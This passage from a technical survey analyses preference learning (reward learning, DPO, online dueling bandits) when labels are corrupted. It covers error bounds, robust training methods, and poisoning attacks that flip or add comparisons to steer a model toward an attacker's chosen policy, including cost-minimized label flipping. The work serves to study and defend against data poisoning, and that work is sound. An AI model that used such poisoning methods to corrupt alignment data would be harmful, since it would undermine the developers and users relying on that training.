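| 10 million | 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.0032 |

Beyond about 10,000 comparisons, corruption dominates the bound, and even unlimited data could at most halve it. Equivalently, corruption dominates once the number of altered labels exceeds d + ln(1/δ), which is about 103 here.

This number can be a tiny share of a large dataset. In the example from the section on fixed datasets, with d = 100, Λ = 2 and s = 0.105, 3.7 million clean comparisons guarantee a gap of at most 0.1. That bound rises to 0.2 if an adversary alters 103 of the labels, and to 2.0 if the adversary alters 1% of them. A bound of 2.0 guarantees nothing, because rewards in the example lie between −1 and 1 and the gap can never be larger than that.

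The actual damage is much smaller if the false labels are spread evenly over the data. Suppose A's true reward is 1 higher than B's, and the adversary changes 1% of the comparisons between them from wins for A to losses. A's share of wins then falls from 73.1% to 72.1%, which lowers the learned reward difference by 0.05.

A bound by Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, has a similar form. Their method, R³M, gives every comparison its own adjustment to the reward difference and penalizes the total size of the adjustments. A large adjustment can then explain a suspicious label without distorting the reward. With a separate reward for every prompt and response, and k altered labels, the squared error of the fit is at most of order

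(k + number of rewards)/n.

The bound goes to zero if k grows more slowly than n, but it stays above some positive value if k is always 1% of n. Bukharin and colleagues don't derive a bound on the policy's gap.

The theorem from Bukharin and colleagues also gives no evidence that the adjustments help. It sets the penalty weight to 1/n, so one unit of adjustment adds as much to the objective as one unit of a label's log loss. But an adjustment of one unit always lowers the log loss by less than 1, so the best adjustments are all zero, and the method becomes ordinary maximum likelihood. The theorem is therefore consistent with the √ζ rate that Zhou and colleagues proved for ordinary maximum likelihood. The algorithm that Bukharin and colleagues use in practice penalizes adjustments less, which limits any one label's influence on the fit.

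### Different coverage for reward learning and DPO

The error of the fit is converted into a gap by multiplying it by a coverage term, which also multiplies the corruption floor. For pessimistic reward learning, this term has order √(dR), where R depends only on the chosen comparison policy and the reference policy. For DPO it has order B√K, where B bounds the length of the policy's weight vector and K is the largest relative condition number of any policy in the class. The DPO bound limits the true reward lost relative to the best penalized policy.

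Suppose the starting model gives response A 49.5% of the time, B 49.5% and C 1%, with the features used before. If it is also the reference policy, R is about 1 for a comparison policy that always answers A. A policy that splits its answers evenly between B and C has a relative condition number of about 25. If the class contains this policy, K in DPO's bound is at least 25, even when A is the best response. The bound contains the square root of K, so poor coverage of C makes the bound about five times as large.

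DPO needs the wider coverage because it has no measure of uncertainty to steer it away from C. Zhou and colleagues cite a proof by Song and colleagues that standard DPO cannot avoid this requirement.

### Random flips at a known rate

Honest mistakes are less harmful than deliberate corruption if they occur at random and at a known rate. Suppose each label is wrong with probability q, independently of everything else. One can then replace each label z, which is 0 or 1, with

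c(z − q), where c = 1/(1 − 2q).

For q = 20%, c is 1.67, so a label of 1 becomes 1.33 and a label of 0 becomes −0.33. The corrected label averages 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1 if the true label is 1, and likewise 0 if the true label is 0. So, on average, a fit to the corrected labels minimizes the same loss as a fit to the true ones.

In the example with a true reward difference of 1, random flips at this rate reduce A's share of wins from 73.1% to 63.9%. With unlimited data, an uncorrected fit would give a difference of 0.57, while the corrected fit approaches 1. The correction makes the labels noisier, which multiplies the sampling error by c, so keeping the original bound takes c² ≈ 2.8 times as many comparisons. The error still shrinks toward zero as the number of comparisons grows.

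In 2024, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed Robust DPO, which applies this correction to DPO. According to Zhou and colleagues, the original analysis showed only that the gap shrinks as n^(−1/4). Zhou and colleagues' own analysis gives n^(−1/2), the usual rate for clean labels.

The correction depends on knowing the rate. If the developer assumes 15% when the true rate is 20%, the fitted difference approaches 0.84 instead of 1, and more data don't reduce the error. The correction can't remove the floor caused by an adversary, who can falsify only the comparisons that involve C.

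### Private labels that are also corrupted

Some systems flip labels on purpose to protect the privacy of the people who supplied them. In randomized response, a device reports a person's true choice with probability 1 − q and the opposite choice otherwise. No one who sees the report can be sure of the person's preference, but the developer knows q and can apply the correction above. Local differential privacy measures the protection with a parameter p. Either report is at most e^p times as likely under one true choice as under the other. For p = 1, q is 26.9% and c is 2.16.

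Zhou and colleagues found that corruption does more harm if it happens after the device randomizes a person's choice. If an adversary changes the choice from 0 to 1 before that step, the false choice goes through the same random flips as an honest one, and the change raises the corrected label by 1 on average. If the adversary changes the reported label afterwards, the correction multiplies the change by c.

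The table shows the resulting terms for d = 100, δ = 0.05, ζ = 1% and p = 1. As before, it leaves out 1/s and the unspecified constants.

| Order of events | Corruption term | Sampling term | Comparisons at which they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption only | √ζ = 0.10 | √(103/n) | 10,300 |
| Corruption, then privacy | √ζ = 0.10 | c√(103/n) | 48,000 |
| Privacy, then corruption | c√ζ = 0.22 | c√(103/n) | 10,300 |

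The adversary would have to alter 4.7% of the choices to raise the floor in the middle row to 0.22. The developer can use the same fit in both cases without knowing when the corruption happened.

In a small experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large with robust DPO on a synthetic dataset of 1,697 financial choices and altered 10% of the labels. At p = 1, the trained model beat the starting model 69.6% of the time when corruption came first and 65.4% when privacy came first. At p = 0.5, the rates were 64.4% and 58.6%. The difference at p = 1 is within the variation between training runs, but the difference at p = 0.5 is larger than that variation would normally produce.

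The experiment tests only a mild form of the effect, because it altered randomly chosen labels instead of the most damaging ones. Applying privacy first also left more labels wrong in total. At p = 0.5, about 44% of the final labels were wrong, compared with 40% in the other order.

### Proved and conjectured limits

Part of the corruption floor is unavoidable. Suppose a prompt has 100 responses with unrelated rewards, and people compare each equally often with one common alternative. An adversary who can corrupt 1% of the comparisons (ζ = 1%) can rewrite every one that involves the best response, so no algorithm can identify that response from the data. In general, corruption can cause a loss of order dζ. Zhou and colleagues attribute the proof for numerical rewards to a 2022 paper by Xuezhou Zhang and colleagues, and argue that the proof extends to comparisons.

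Under uniform coverage, the upper bound ζ/(sξ) matches this limit up to the factor 1/s when ξ is close to 1/d. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that the factor 1/ξ is also necessary when ξ is smaller.

Without uniform coverage, their upper bound is of order √ζ, but the proved lower bound is of order ζ. Whether the square root is necessary depends on how coverage is measured. Suppose 10% of prompts ask about medicine, and the reward of response C to these prompts is either 1 higher or 1 lower than that of the reference policy's response. Just under 1% of all comparisons involve C, and an adversary who can corrupt ζ = 1% of comparisons replaces the labels on those with coin tosses. The data then have the same distribution in both cases, so every algorithm loses at least 0.05 in one of them.

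A policy that gives C to medical prompts has a coverage factor Λ of 0.1/√0.01 = 1, so this loss is half of Λ√ζ. The same construction works for smaller ζ if the share of medical prompts is √ζ, so a bound in terms of Λ can't improve on √ζ. But the relative condition number R is 0.1/0.01 = 10 in this example and grows as ζ shrinks, so a bound of order ζ for fixed R is still possible.

For private labels, an earlier lower bound by Chowdhury and colleagues shows that the factor c in the sampling term is necessary. The extra c in the corruption term has been proved necessary only for simpler problems, such as estimating an average. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that comparisons also require it under uniform coverage, but suspect that √c could be enough in general.

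## An adversary who flips labels during online learning

With a fixed dataset, an adversary can put false labels where data are scarce, and the learner can't collect more. An online learner chooses what to compare next and can limit how much any single answer counts. Di and colleagues' algorithm, RCDB, does both, and its extra loss grows in proportion to the number of flipped labels.

### The flip budget and the total loss

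In each of T rounds, the algorithm picks two responses to a prompt and a person compares them. The adversary sees the pair and the honest label and can reverse up to C labels in total, but cannot change the prompts, the responses or their features. Rewards are linear in d features, feature vectors have length at most 1, and the reward's weight vector has length at most B.

The total loss over all rounds, which the papers call regret, measures performance. The loss in one round is

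2 × (best true reward) − (true reward of the first response) − (true reward of the second).

If the best response to a prompt is worth 1 and the algorithm compares responses worth 0.9 and 0.6, it loses 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. Both responses count, so an algorithm that keeps comparing good candidates with a poor one accumulates a large loss. Some papers use a weaker measure that counts only the better response of each pair.

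### Less weight for unusual comparisons

Let x be the difference between the two feature vectors in a comparison. The algorithm maintains a matrix Σ, which is λI plus s times the weighted sum of xxᵀ over the earlier comparisons. The uncertainty of a new comparison is u = √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x). It is small if many earlier pairs differed in the same direction of feature space, and large if few did. Each round has four steps:

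1. Fit the reward by regularized maximum likelihood, multiplying each earlier comparison's contribution by its weight.
2. Score every pair of responses by the sum of their estimated rewards plus a bonus fu, where f is the radius of the confidence set. Pick the pair with the highest score.
3. Receive the label, which may be false.
4. Give the comparison the weight w = min(1, u₀/u), where u₀ is a fixed threshold.

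Suppose each earlier comparison involves only one of two features, with a total weight of 10,000 on the first and 100 on the second. With s = 0.105 and λ = 1, a new pair that differs by 1 in the first feature has an uncertainty u of 0.031, and one that differs by 1 in the second has an uncertainty of 0.295. A flipped label can shift the fit by at most wu, measured in the norm set by Σ. If all weights were 1, a flip on the second feature could therefore shift the fit almost ten times as far as a flip on the first.

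Di and colleagues set the threshold u₀ to √(d/s)/C, which is 0.044 when the adversary can flip C = 100 labels. The comparison on the first feature keeps its full weight, but the comparison on the second gets a weight of 0.15, so flipping its label can shift the fit by at most 0.044. All C flips can shift the fit by at most Cu₀ = √(d/s). Ordinary label noise causes an error of about the same size, so the confidence set needs to be only a constant factor wider than it would be without an adversary.

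The weight depends only on the pair, so honest labels on unusual pairs also lose influence. The algorithm therefore learns more slowly about rarely compared features, even if the adversary never acts. Di and colleagues adapted the weights from He and colleagues' 2022 method for numerical rewards.

### The bound on total loss

With probability at least 1 − δ, the total loss of RCDB is at most of order

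d√T/s + dC/s,

up to logarithms. The proof starts with a single round, where the loss is at most 2fu. The algorithm could have paired the best response with either of the two it chose. It preferred the chosen pair, so the loss cannot exceed what the bonus for that pair allows.

Each comparison also reduces the uncertainty of similar ones later, so the sum of wu² over all rounds is at most of order d/s. In rounds with full weight, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then limits the sum of u to √(dT/s). Multiplying by f, which is of order √(d/s), gives the first term of the bound. In rounds with reduced weight, u equals wu²/u₀, so the sum of u is at most d/(su₀), and multiplying by f gives dC/s.

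Without the weights, the radius f would have to grow in proportion to C, and the bound would contain C√(dT/s). For d = 100, s = 0.105, T = 1 million rounds and C = 100 flips, that term is about 3.1 million, while dC/s is about 95,000. The largest possible loss is 4 million when B = 1.

### A matching lower bound

For any d, C and s and any large enough T, every algorithm loses at least order (d√T + dC)/s on some problem. The dC/s term comes from a problem with d unrelated responses, one worth 1/4 and the others worth 0. Whenever the learner compares the best response with another, the adversary makes the label as random as a coin toss. With d = 100 and a budget that covers 100 such comparisons, at least half of the responses have been in fewer than 100 comparisons after 2,500 rounds. If the best response is among them, the labels so far give no information about it.

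A small slope makes the adversary's work cheaper. If the preference function is a straight line with slope 0.1, people choose the best response over another 52.5% of the time. Flipping 2.5% of the labels is enough to turn this into 50%, so 100 flips last for about 4,000 comparisons. (Di and colleagues obtain the factor 1/s by stretching the rewards instead.)

The adversary in this construction flips only comparisons that involve the best response. An adversary who had to commit before seeing the pair would use many flips on other comparisons. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, compare the two kinds of adversary for numerical rewards. The corruption term in the regret is of order dC if the adversary sees the chosen action first. If the adversary commits beforehand, the term is of order √d times a total that counts the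 largest change to any action in each round. For d = 100, a unit of corruption adds about 100 to the regret in the first case and 10 in the second. Di and Gu also prove that regret of order d√T + dC is achievable against the stronger adversary when the true reward changes every round, although their method for general action sets takes too much computation to run.

### From total loss to the number of comparisons

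If the prompts come from a fixed distribution, a developer can pick one of the T rounds at random and keep the rule that the algorithm used in it. The expected gap of that rule is at most the average loss per round. Leaving out constants and logarithms, an average loss of ε requires both

T ≥ d²/(sε)² and T ≥ dC/(sε).

For d = 100, s = 0.105 and ε = 0.1, the first condition requires about 91 million comparisons, and the second requires about 9,500 for every label the adversary can flip. The adversary therefore makes little difference unless it can flip more than about 9,500 labels. If it can flip 100,000, the requirement rises to about 950 million comparisons.

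If the adversary can flip a fixed share ζ of the labels, C grows with T and the bound on the average loss never falls below dζ/s. In the example, this floor is 0.1 or lower only if ζ is at most 0.0105%, or about one label in 9,500. At ζ = 1% the floor is 9.5, more than twice the largest possible loss in a round. The floor is proportional to ζ, whereas the floor for fixed datasets without uniform coverage grows as √ζ.

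### When nobody knows the number of flips

The threshold u₀ depends on C, which a developer rarely knows. Di and colleagues replace C with a tolerance that the developer chooses. The theorem guarantees the resulting bound only if the adversary makes no more flips than the tolerance. A tolerance of √T leaves the bound at order d√T/s, so protecting against that many flips increases the bound by only a constant factor. In the example with 91 million rounds, this tolerance covers about 9,500 flips.

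An algorithm that protects against many more flips must accept greater loss when feedback is honest. He et al. proved for numerical rewards that an algorithm with nearly optimal loss under honest feedback can lose a constant amount per round once the adversary's budget is well above √T. Such an algorithm seldom tries responses that look inferior, so an adversary who can falsify all of those rare trials can make the best response look inferior until the end. A general method can adapt to an unknown budget, but only if the adversary commits before seeing the learner's choice.

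### A better leading term for the logistic function

The lower bound uses a preference function that has the same small slope everywhere. The logistic function is steeper when the two responses are similarly good, but RCDB doesn't benefit from this because it computes its matrix Σ as if the slope were s for every comparison.

Di and colleagues' refined algorithm, RCDB-S, estimates a separate slope for each comparison. It adds the uncertainty of the reward difference to the estimated difference, which gives the largest plausible difference, and uses the slope at that point. Its total loss is at most of order

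dB^1.5 √T + dBC/s + d²B²(1/s² + B/s).

At B = 5, reward differences can reach 10 and 1/s is about 22,000. The factor that replaces 1/s in the leading term, B^1.5, is about 11.

The slope constant remains in the other two terms. Early in learning, the algorithm compares responses with very different rewards, which produces the last term. The adversary can also wait for such comparisons, so 1/s stays in the corruption term. The lower bound does not show whether the logistic function requires 1/s in that term.

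Because its last term is large, the refined bound becomes smaller than the original only after many rounds. With honest labels and d = 100, this takes about 1.4 million rounds at B = 1 and about 3 quadrillion at B = 5. These figures leave out the constants in the paper's full bound, which are 150 for the leading term and 10,000 for the last term.

### Simulated attacks

Di and colleagues tested RCDB on a problem with five features, 32 responses and logistic choices. Each run lasted 2,000 rounds, and the adversary could flip 45 labels, or about √T. They averaged ten runs for each of four attacks:

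- The greedy attack flips the first 45 labels.
- The random attack flips each label with a fixed probability until the budget runs out.
- The "adversarial" attack flips a label only if it agrees with the more likely choice, and so leaves honest mistakes in place.
- The misleading attack makes one inferior response win every comparison until the budget runs out.

RCDB had the lowest total loss under all four attacks. The most informative baseline is MaxPairUCB, which selects pairs by the same rule but gives every comparison full weight. The other two baselines were MaxInP, which compares the pair with the most uncertain difference among promising responses, and CoLSTIM, which compares the apparent best response with its toughest competitor. CoLSTIM came second under the greedy and random attacks but did worst under the misleading one. Di and colleagues tuned the baselines separately for each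 attack, while RCDB's settings depended only on the number of flips. In another test, which used the greedy attack with 20 to 200 flips, the loss grew roughly linearly with the number of flips, as the theorem predicts.

The theorem gives no useful limit on the loss in these runs. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its bound is about 25,000, but the maximum possible loss in 2,000 rounds of this problem is 16,000. The simulations also search all pairs of 32 responses, which would be impossible for all the text a language model can produce.

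### Labels that arrive late

*Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026) applies the same weights to late labels. The total loss is of order d(√T + C + D), ignoring the slope constant, where D is the average delay if delays are random and the square root of the total delay if an adversary chooses them. A missing label, like a false one, can distort the fit by at most the threshold u₀, which is now √d/(C + D). If m labels are missing at the same time, their delays add up to at least about m²/2, so a total delay of 10,000 rounds allows at most about 141 missing labels at once.

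Oh computes the weights from all pairs chosen so far, including those whose labels are still missing. Using only the pairs with labels would add a term proportional to C × D to the bound. The method also learns to predict features that become visible only after the choice, such as the delivery time of a meal, and this adds another term to the bound. In simulations without such features, it lost less than RCDB when labels were both late and corrupted.

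### Several imperfect sources

In multi-step problems, corrupted labels can also affect what the learner finds out about the environment, because they influence which policies it tries. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with M sources of feedback, such as labellers or automated judges. In each of T episodes, every source compares the same two trajectories, one from the current policy and one from a fixed reference policy. Each source's choice probabilities may differ from the ideal ones by at most ω in total over the T episodes. Given the pair, the sources choose independently, so this model covers biased labellers but not an adversary who sees each honest label before reversing it.

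If the transition probabilities are known and the reward is linear, the total loss is of order

d√(T/M) + dω.

With 10,000 episodes and ω = 50, the two terms are equal when there are four sources, and adding more sources can at most halve the bound. A budget of ω = 50 allows an average error of only half a percentage point in a source's choice probabilities. A labeller who is always five points off would need ω = 500. The limit must also hold whichever pairs the learner chooses, so a source with fixed choice probabilities can be off by at most ω/T on any pair that the learner could keep choosing.

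Shi and colleagues again give unusual comparisons less weight. They construct a problem on which pooling all labels with equal weight loses order ω√T, or about 5,000 in the example. They also prove that every algorithm loses at least order ω on some problem. In the problem used for this proof, the probability of beating the reference policy is only ω/T higher for one action than for the other, but every source answers at random, so no algorithm can tell which action is better, however many sources there are.

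If the learner must also estimate the transitions, which it observes without corruption, the bound gains the terms Hpω and √(H²p³T), where p is the number of features that describe the transitions. Extra sources do not reduce either term, because they judge the same two episodes and add no information about the environment. With d = p = 10 and H = 5, the second term is at least 15.8 times d√(T/M) for every M, so extra sources barely reduce the bound. These terms do not arise for a language model, because its transitions are known.

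The loss here is a shortfall in win rate against a fixed reference policy, so the weak-opponent problem that SE-POPO addresses remains.

### Protecting the worst outcomes

A policy with a good average reward may still fail badly in a few episodes. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, judge a policy by its conditional value-at-risk, the average total reward in the worst fraction α of episodes. After each episode, a person compares it with a fixed reference episode. As in Di and colleagues' setting, the adversary sees the honest labels and can flip up to C of them.

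For known transitions, the total loss is of order

(d/s)√(T/α) + dC/(sα).

With α = 0.05, the first term is 4.5 times as large as for the ordinary average, and the corruption term is 20 times as large. Conditional value-at-risk in effect multiplies the weight of the worst episodes by up to 1/α and ignores the rest. An adversary can concentrate the damage on the worst episodes, so the effect of each flip may be multiplied by the full 1/α. Statistical errors are spread over all episodes, and because the multipliers average 1, the proof can limit the increase in their effect to a factor of 1/√α.

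Unknown transitions add a term of order (H/α)S√(AT) for S states and A actions, again assuming that the learner observes the transitions without corruption. The factor 1/α appears because errors in estimated probabilities are divided by α. For example, let α = 0.05, and suppose an episode's reward is 0 with probability 2% and 1 otherwise. The average reward in the worst 5% of episodes is then 1 − 0.02/0.05 = 0.6. If the learner's estimate of the 2% is off by one percentage point, its estimate of this average is off by 0.01/0.05 = 0.2.

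| Work | Transitions | What can corrupt the feedback | Corruption term, known transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Di and colleagues | None (single step) | An adversary who sees each honest label and flips up to C | dC/s |
| Shi and colleagues | Known, or learned from clean observations | Biased sources, each with a total error of at most ω in its choice probabilities | dω |
| Ni and Lai | Known, or learned from clean observations | An adversary who sees each honest label and flips up to C | dC/(sα) |

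Ni and Lai tested their method on a small two-step problem with α = 0.2, 20 flips and 6,000 episodes, using four attacks modelled on those of Di and colleagues. With known transitions, the method's average total loss was 2,603 to 2,700, depending on the attack. A version that gave every comparison full weight, and widened its confidence set to compensate, had an average total loss of 5,367 to 5,505. With unknown transitions, the loss was 3,559 to 3,630 for their method and 5,943 to 6,026 for the full-weight version.

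A third version assumed honest labels and sometimes lost less than the robust methods, because its narrower confidence set led to less exploration. But with known transitions and 80 flips, that set excluded the true reward at some point in each of the ten trials, while the sets of both robust methods always contained it.

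## How many poisoned comparisons impose a chosen policy

The last two sections bounded the damage an adversary can do with a given number of false labels. This section covers how many false comparisons an adversary needs to impose a policy of its choice. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) answers this for an attacker who adds comparisons to a dataset, choosing both the responses and the labels. The attacker knows the existing data and the training method, and succeeds if the trained policy is close enough to the chosen one.

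### Adding false comparisons

The theorems assume linear rewards and log-linear policies. Training minimizes the sum of the log losses plus a regularizer. The regularizer is λ/2 times the squared length of the reward weights for reward learning, and λ/2 times the squared distance between the policy's weights and the reference policy's weights for DPO.

If the whole dataset is false, only the regularizer counteracts the attack. Let W be the length of the reward weights that make the target the best penalized policy. The regularizer's total pull against these weights is λW², and each comparison can offset at most 0.278 of it, so λW²/0.278 comparisons are enough. For DPO the number is λD²/0.278, where D is the distance between the target policy's weights and the reference policy's. The table covers single-step problems and leaves out the attacker's tolerance for missing the target slightly.

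| Method | Whole dataset false | Enough when added to n clean comparisons | Necessary when added to n clean comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward learning | λW²/0.278 | (λW² + 2nW)/0.278 | No bound proved |
| DPO | λD²/0.278 | (λ + βn) × E × (3P + P₀)/0.278 | λD²/0.278 − n |

E is the distance between the target policy's weights and the weights DPO would learn from the clean data. P and P₀ are the lengths of the target policy's and the reference policy's weight vectors.

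Suppose λ = 1, β = 0.1 and D = 10, and both methods use the same features, so W = βD = 1. With no clean data, 4 false comparisons are enough for reward learning and 360 for DPO. With 10,000 clean comparisons, the bound for reward learning rises to about 72,000, or about seven false comparisons per clean one. For DPO, it is about 1.1 million if P₀ = 0 and E = 10. These upper bounds are too large to show that an attack would need few false comparisons.

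The lower bound for DPO subtracts n because every existing comparison might favor the target. In the example, the bound is negative once there are 360 clean comparisons, so it no longer rules out any number of poisoned comparisons. With 10,000 clean comparisons, the bound is positive only if D exceeds 53.

Without a KL penalty, reward learning produces a deterministic policy, and the attacker needs the target policy to beat, by a margin m, every policy that differs from it in one state. If every comparison in the dataset is false, λm²SA/(0.278v²) comparisons are enough, where SA is the number of state-action pairs and v measures how well the features separate the target from those other policies. With λ = 1, m = 0.1, SA = 50 and v = 0.5, 8 comparisons are enough.

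### Is DPO harder to poison?

Nika and colleagues divide the lower bound for DPO by the upper bound for reward learning. The ratio grows with D, and they conclude that DPO tends more strongly to stay near the reference policy when the target is far away. In the example, the ratio is about 90 with no clean data but drops below 1 at 44 clean comparisons. From that point on, the theorem doesn't establish which method is harder to poison.

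Even the ratio of 90 comes from the regularizer. When the features are the same, DPO's weights are 1/β times as large as the reward weights, so the same λ penalizes them 1/β² = 100 times as heavily. If the developer set λ to 0.01 for DPO, 4 false comparisons would be enough for DPO too.

### Flipping existing labels

An attacker who can only reverse labels has fewer options. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses the fact that, in log-linear DPO, flipping a label shifts the gradient of the loss by β times the difference between the two responses' features, whatever the current weights are. If feature vectors have length at most 1, each shift has length at most 2β. For training to end exactly at the target, the shifts must cancel the gradient of the clean loss there. If that gradient has length G, the attacker needs at least G/(2β) flips.

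Suppose there are 10,000 comparisons, β = 0.1, and the clean data pull away from the target with an average gradient of length 0.02 per comparison. Then G is 200, and the attacker must flip at least 1,000 labels, or 10%. With a million comparisons and the same average, the attacker must flip at least 100,000.

Yang and colleagues say that an earlier result by Nika and colleagues shows that an attacker who adds data must add a number of comparisons proportional to the size of the original dataset. But the proportional terms appear only in that result's upper bounds, which show that this many comparisons are enough, not that they are necessary. The gradient argument does show that they are necessary, because each added comparison also contributes a gradient of length at most 2β. Collecting more honest data therefore raises the number of false comparisons an attacker needs, but not their share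 of the data.

A second theorem gives conditions under which k flips cannot reach the target. With β = 0.1, 100 flips can move the gradient by up to 20 if all shifts point the same way, but by at most 6.6 if no two shifts have a cosine similarity above 0.1 in absolute value. The lower limit rarely helps in a large dataset, since one near-duplicate pair is enough to bring it back to about 20. Checking either condition requires the clean labels, which a developer who suspects an attack doesn't have.

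A known attack may have flipped far more labels than it needed to. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, prove upper and lower bounds on the smallest total change in choice probabilities that produces a given reward. With fixed features, the fitted reward depends on the labels only through one weighted total per feature, so many changes cancel. If 1,000 people compare the same two responses, and an attacker reverses 60 votes in one direction and 40 in the other, the lower bound is 20. The possible reduction is largest when there are many more comparisons than features, as is common for language models. The bounds assume that the attacker can adjust probabilities continuously, so they are only approximate when each pair has one label.

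### Removing influential pairs in advance

The fixed gradient shift is also useful for defense. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) defines a pair's influence as the length of its shift, which is β times the length of the feature difference. Reversing a label leaves this length unchanged, so a developer can compute it before training without knowing which labels are false. The paper's method discards the k pairs with the greatest influence, where k is an upper limit on the number of flips, whereas trimmed likelihood discards the records that fit worst.

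A softer version keeps every pair but gives the k most influential ones less weight. With k = 2 and the temperature set to 1, the top two pairs get weights of 0.14 and 0.37. This resembles uncertainty weighting in online learning, except that the weights depend on a pair's rank rather than on how unusual its direction is.

Let q be the greatest influence among the remaining pairs and T the total influence of the removed ones. The main theorem holds for every set of at most k flips and all weights within a fixed distance of the reference policy's. It compares the gradient of the trimmed loss on the attacked data with that of the full loss on clean data. The difference is at most

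b + kq/(n − k), with b ≤ (kq + T)/n.

The first term, b, is the bias that trimming would cause even if no labels were flipped. The second is the effect of flipped labels in the pairs that remain.

If ten pairs have influences of 1.8, 1.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and k = 2, trimming removes the first two pairs, so T = 3.3 and q = 0.6.

| Method | Bias from trimming | Effect of two flips | Total |
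|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 3.3/10 = 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Trimming, largest b the formula allows | (1.2 + 3.3)/10 = 0.45 | 1.2/8 = 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Trimming, if b is zero | 0 | 1.2/8 = 0.15 | 0.15 |

For every dataset, the formula gives a worse guarantee for trimming than for ordinary DPO. In ordinary DPO, k flips can shift the gradient by at most T/n, and the formula for trimming adds other positive terms to T/n. Trimming can have the better guarantee only if the actual bias b is well below its limit. In the best case, the remaining pairs have the same average gradient as the full set, and b is zero.

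Influential pairs are also the most informative. If the ten pairs have a single feature and β = 1, the two removed pairs supply about 80% of the information about its weight near the reference policy. Removing them reduces the curvature of the loss, so the same gradient error moves the weights further.

A second theorem bounds the distance between the two sets of weights by the gradient difference divided by a lower limit on the curvature. The KL divergence between the policies is at most half the square of this distance. With 384 features and β = 1, as in the main experiment, this lower limit is at most 0.0026 if training changes all the weights. A gradient difference of 0.01 then allows a distance of 3.8 and a KL divergence of 7.4. Adding a regularizer increases the curvature but introduces its own bias.

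These theorems measure the distance from the policy that DPO would learn from clean data, and they do not bound the gap under the true reward. If poor coverage would leave a gap of 0.3 even with clean data, a perfect defense leaves the same gap. For rewards between 0 and 1, a KL divergence of x from the clean policy adds at most √(x/2) to the gap, by Pinsker's inequality. A divergence of 0.018 adds at most 0.095, and one of 0.118 adds at most 0.24.

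### Experiments on three datasets

Yang and colleagues trained log-linear policies on 160,000 comparisons from SHP, using features from a small frozen language model. They flipped 30% of the labels in three ways: at random, on the most influential pairs, or to push training toward a chosen policy. The table gives the KL divergence from the clean policy (lower is better), measured over 100 candidate responses to each test prompt.

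| Method | No attack | Random | Most influential | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with regularizer | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft trimming | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Trimming with regularizer | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Robust DPO (corrects for random flips) | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
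| Wasserstein robust DPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trimming does best against the attack on the most influential pairs, because it removes exactly the flipped ones. The remaining 0.018 comes from losing those pairs. Against the targeted attack, trimming does worse than no defense. It removed only 42% of the flipped labels, so their share fell only from 30% to 25%, and it also removed many informative pairs that had not been flipped.

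Trimming with the regularizer reduces the divergence under the targeted attack from 0.289 to 0.118, but the regularizer alone reduces it to 0.130. Removing the same number of random pairs is 0.009 worse than trimming by influence, so the choice of pairs matters here. Wasserstein robust DPO has the lowest divergence under this attack, but its result barely depends on the labels, which would also be true of a method that learned little from them.

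The starting policy would be a useful baseline. Its weights are midway between the attack's target and the clean solution, which are 40.3 apart, so it is about 20.2 from the clean solution. After the targeted attack, regularized trimming ends up 21.2 from the clean solution. By this measure, skipping preference training would have been slightly better than using the defense.

The zeros in the "no attack" column apply when the developer knows there was no attack and removes nothing. When the developer prepared for 48,000 flips and none occurred, trimming had a divergence of 0.018 and soft trimming 0.007.

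A smaller experiment used 6,000 training comparisons from each of three datasets and measured the divergence over only the two responses in each test pair. Its numbers are not comparable with those above. All the attacks were targeted.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Regularizer only | Trimming | Trimming with regularizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
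| SHP | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

At 5%, the regularized defense at least doubles the divergence, because its bias is larger than the effect of the attack. At 30%, it cuts the divergence by more than 40% on HH-RLHF and by more than half on the other two datasets, but nearly all the improvement comes from the regularizer.

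Yang and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels and varied the developer's budget, the share of labels assumed to be flipped, from 0 to 32%. On HH-RLHF, the divergence for trimming alone rose from 0.082 with nothing removed to 0.110 at a budget of 32%. With the regularizer, it stayed between 0.063 and 0.064. They also chose the budget by comparing each policy with the clean one on held-out prompts, which a real developer could not do. The best budget was 0 in eight of nine runs for trimming alone and 32% in eight of nine with the regularizer, so it is a poor estimate of how many labels are false.

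The theorems do not cover neural networks whose features change during training, because a pair's influence then changes too. In a test with a small nonlinear policy and 30% of labels flipped, the divergence was 0.213 for ordinary DPO, 0.141 with the regularizer and 0.115 with regularized trimming. Recomputing the influences every 500 steps lowered the last figure to 0.106.

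## Experiments that vary the data or the reward model

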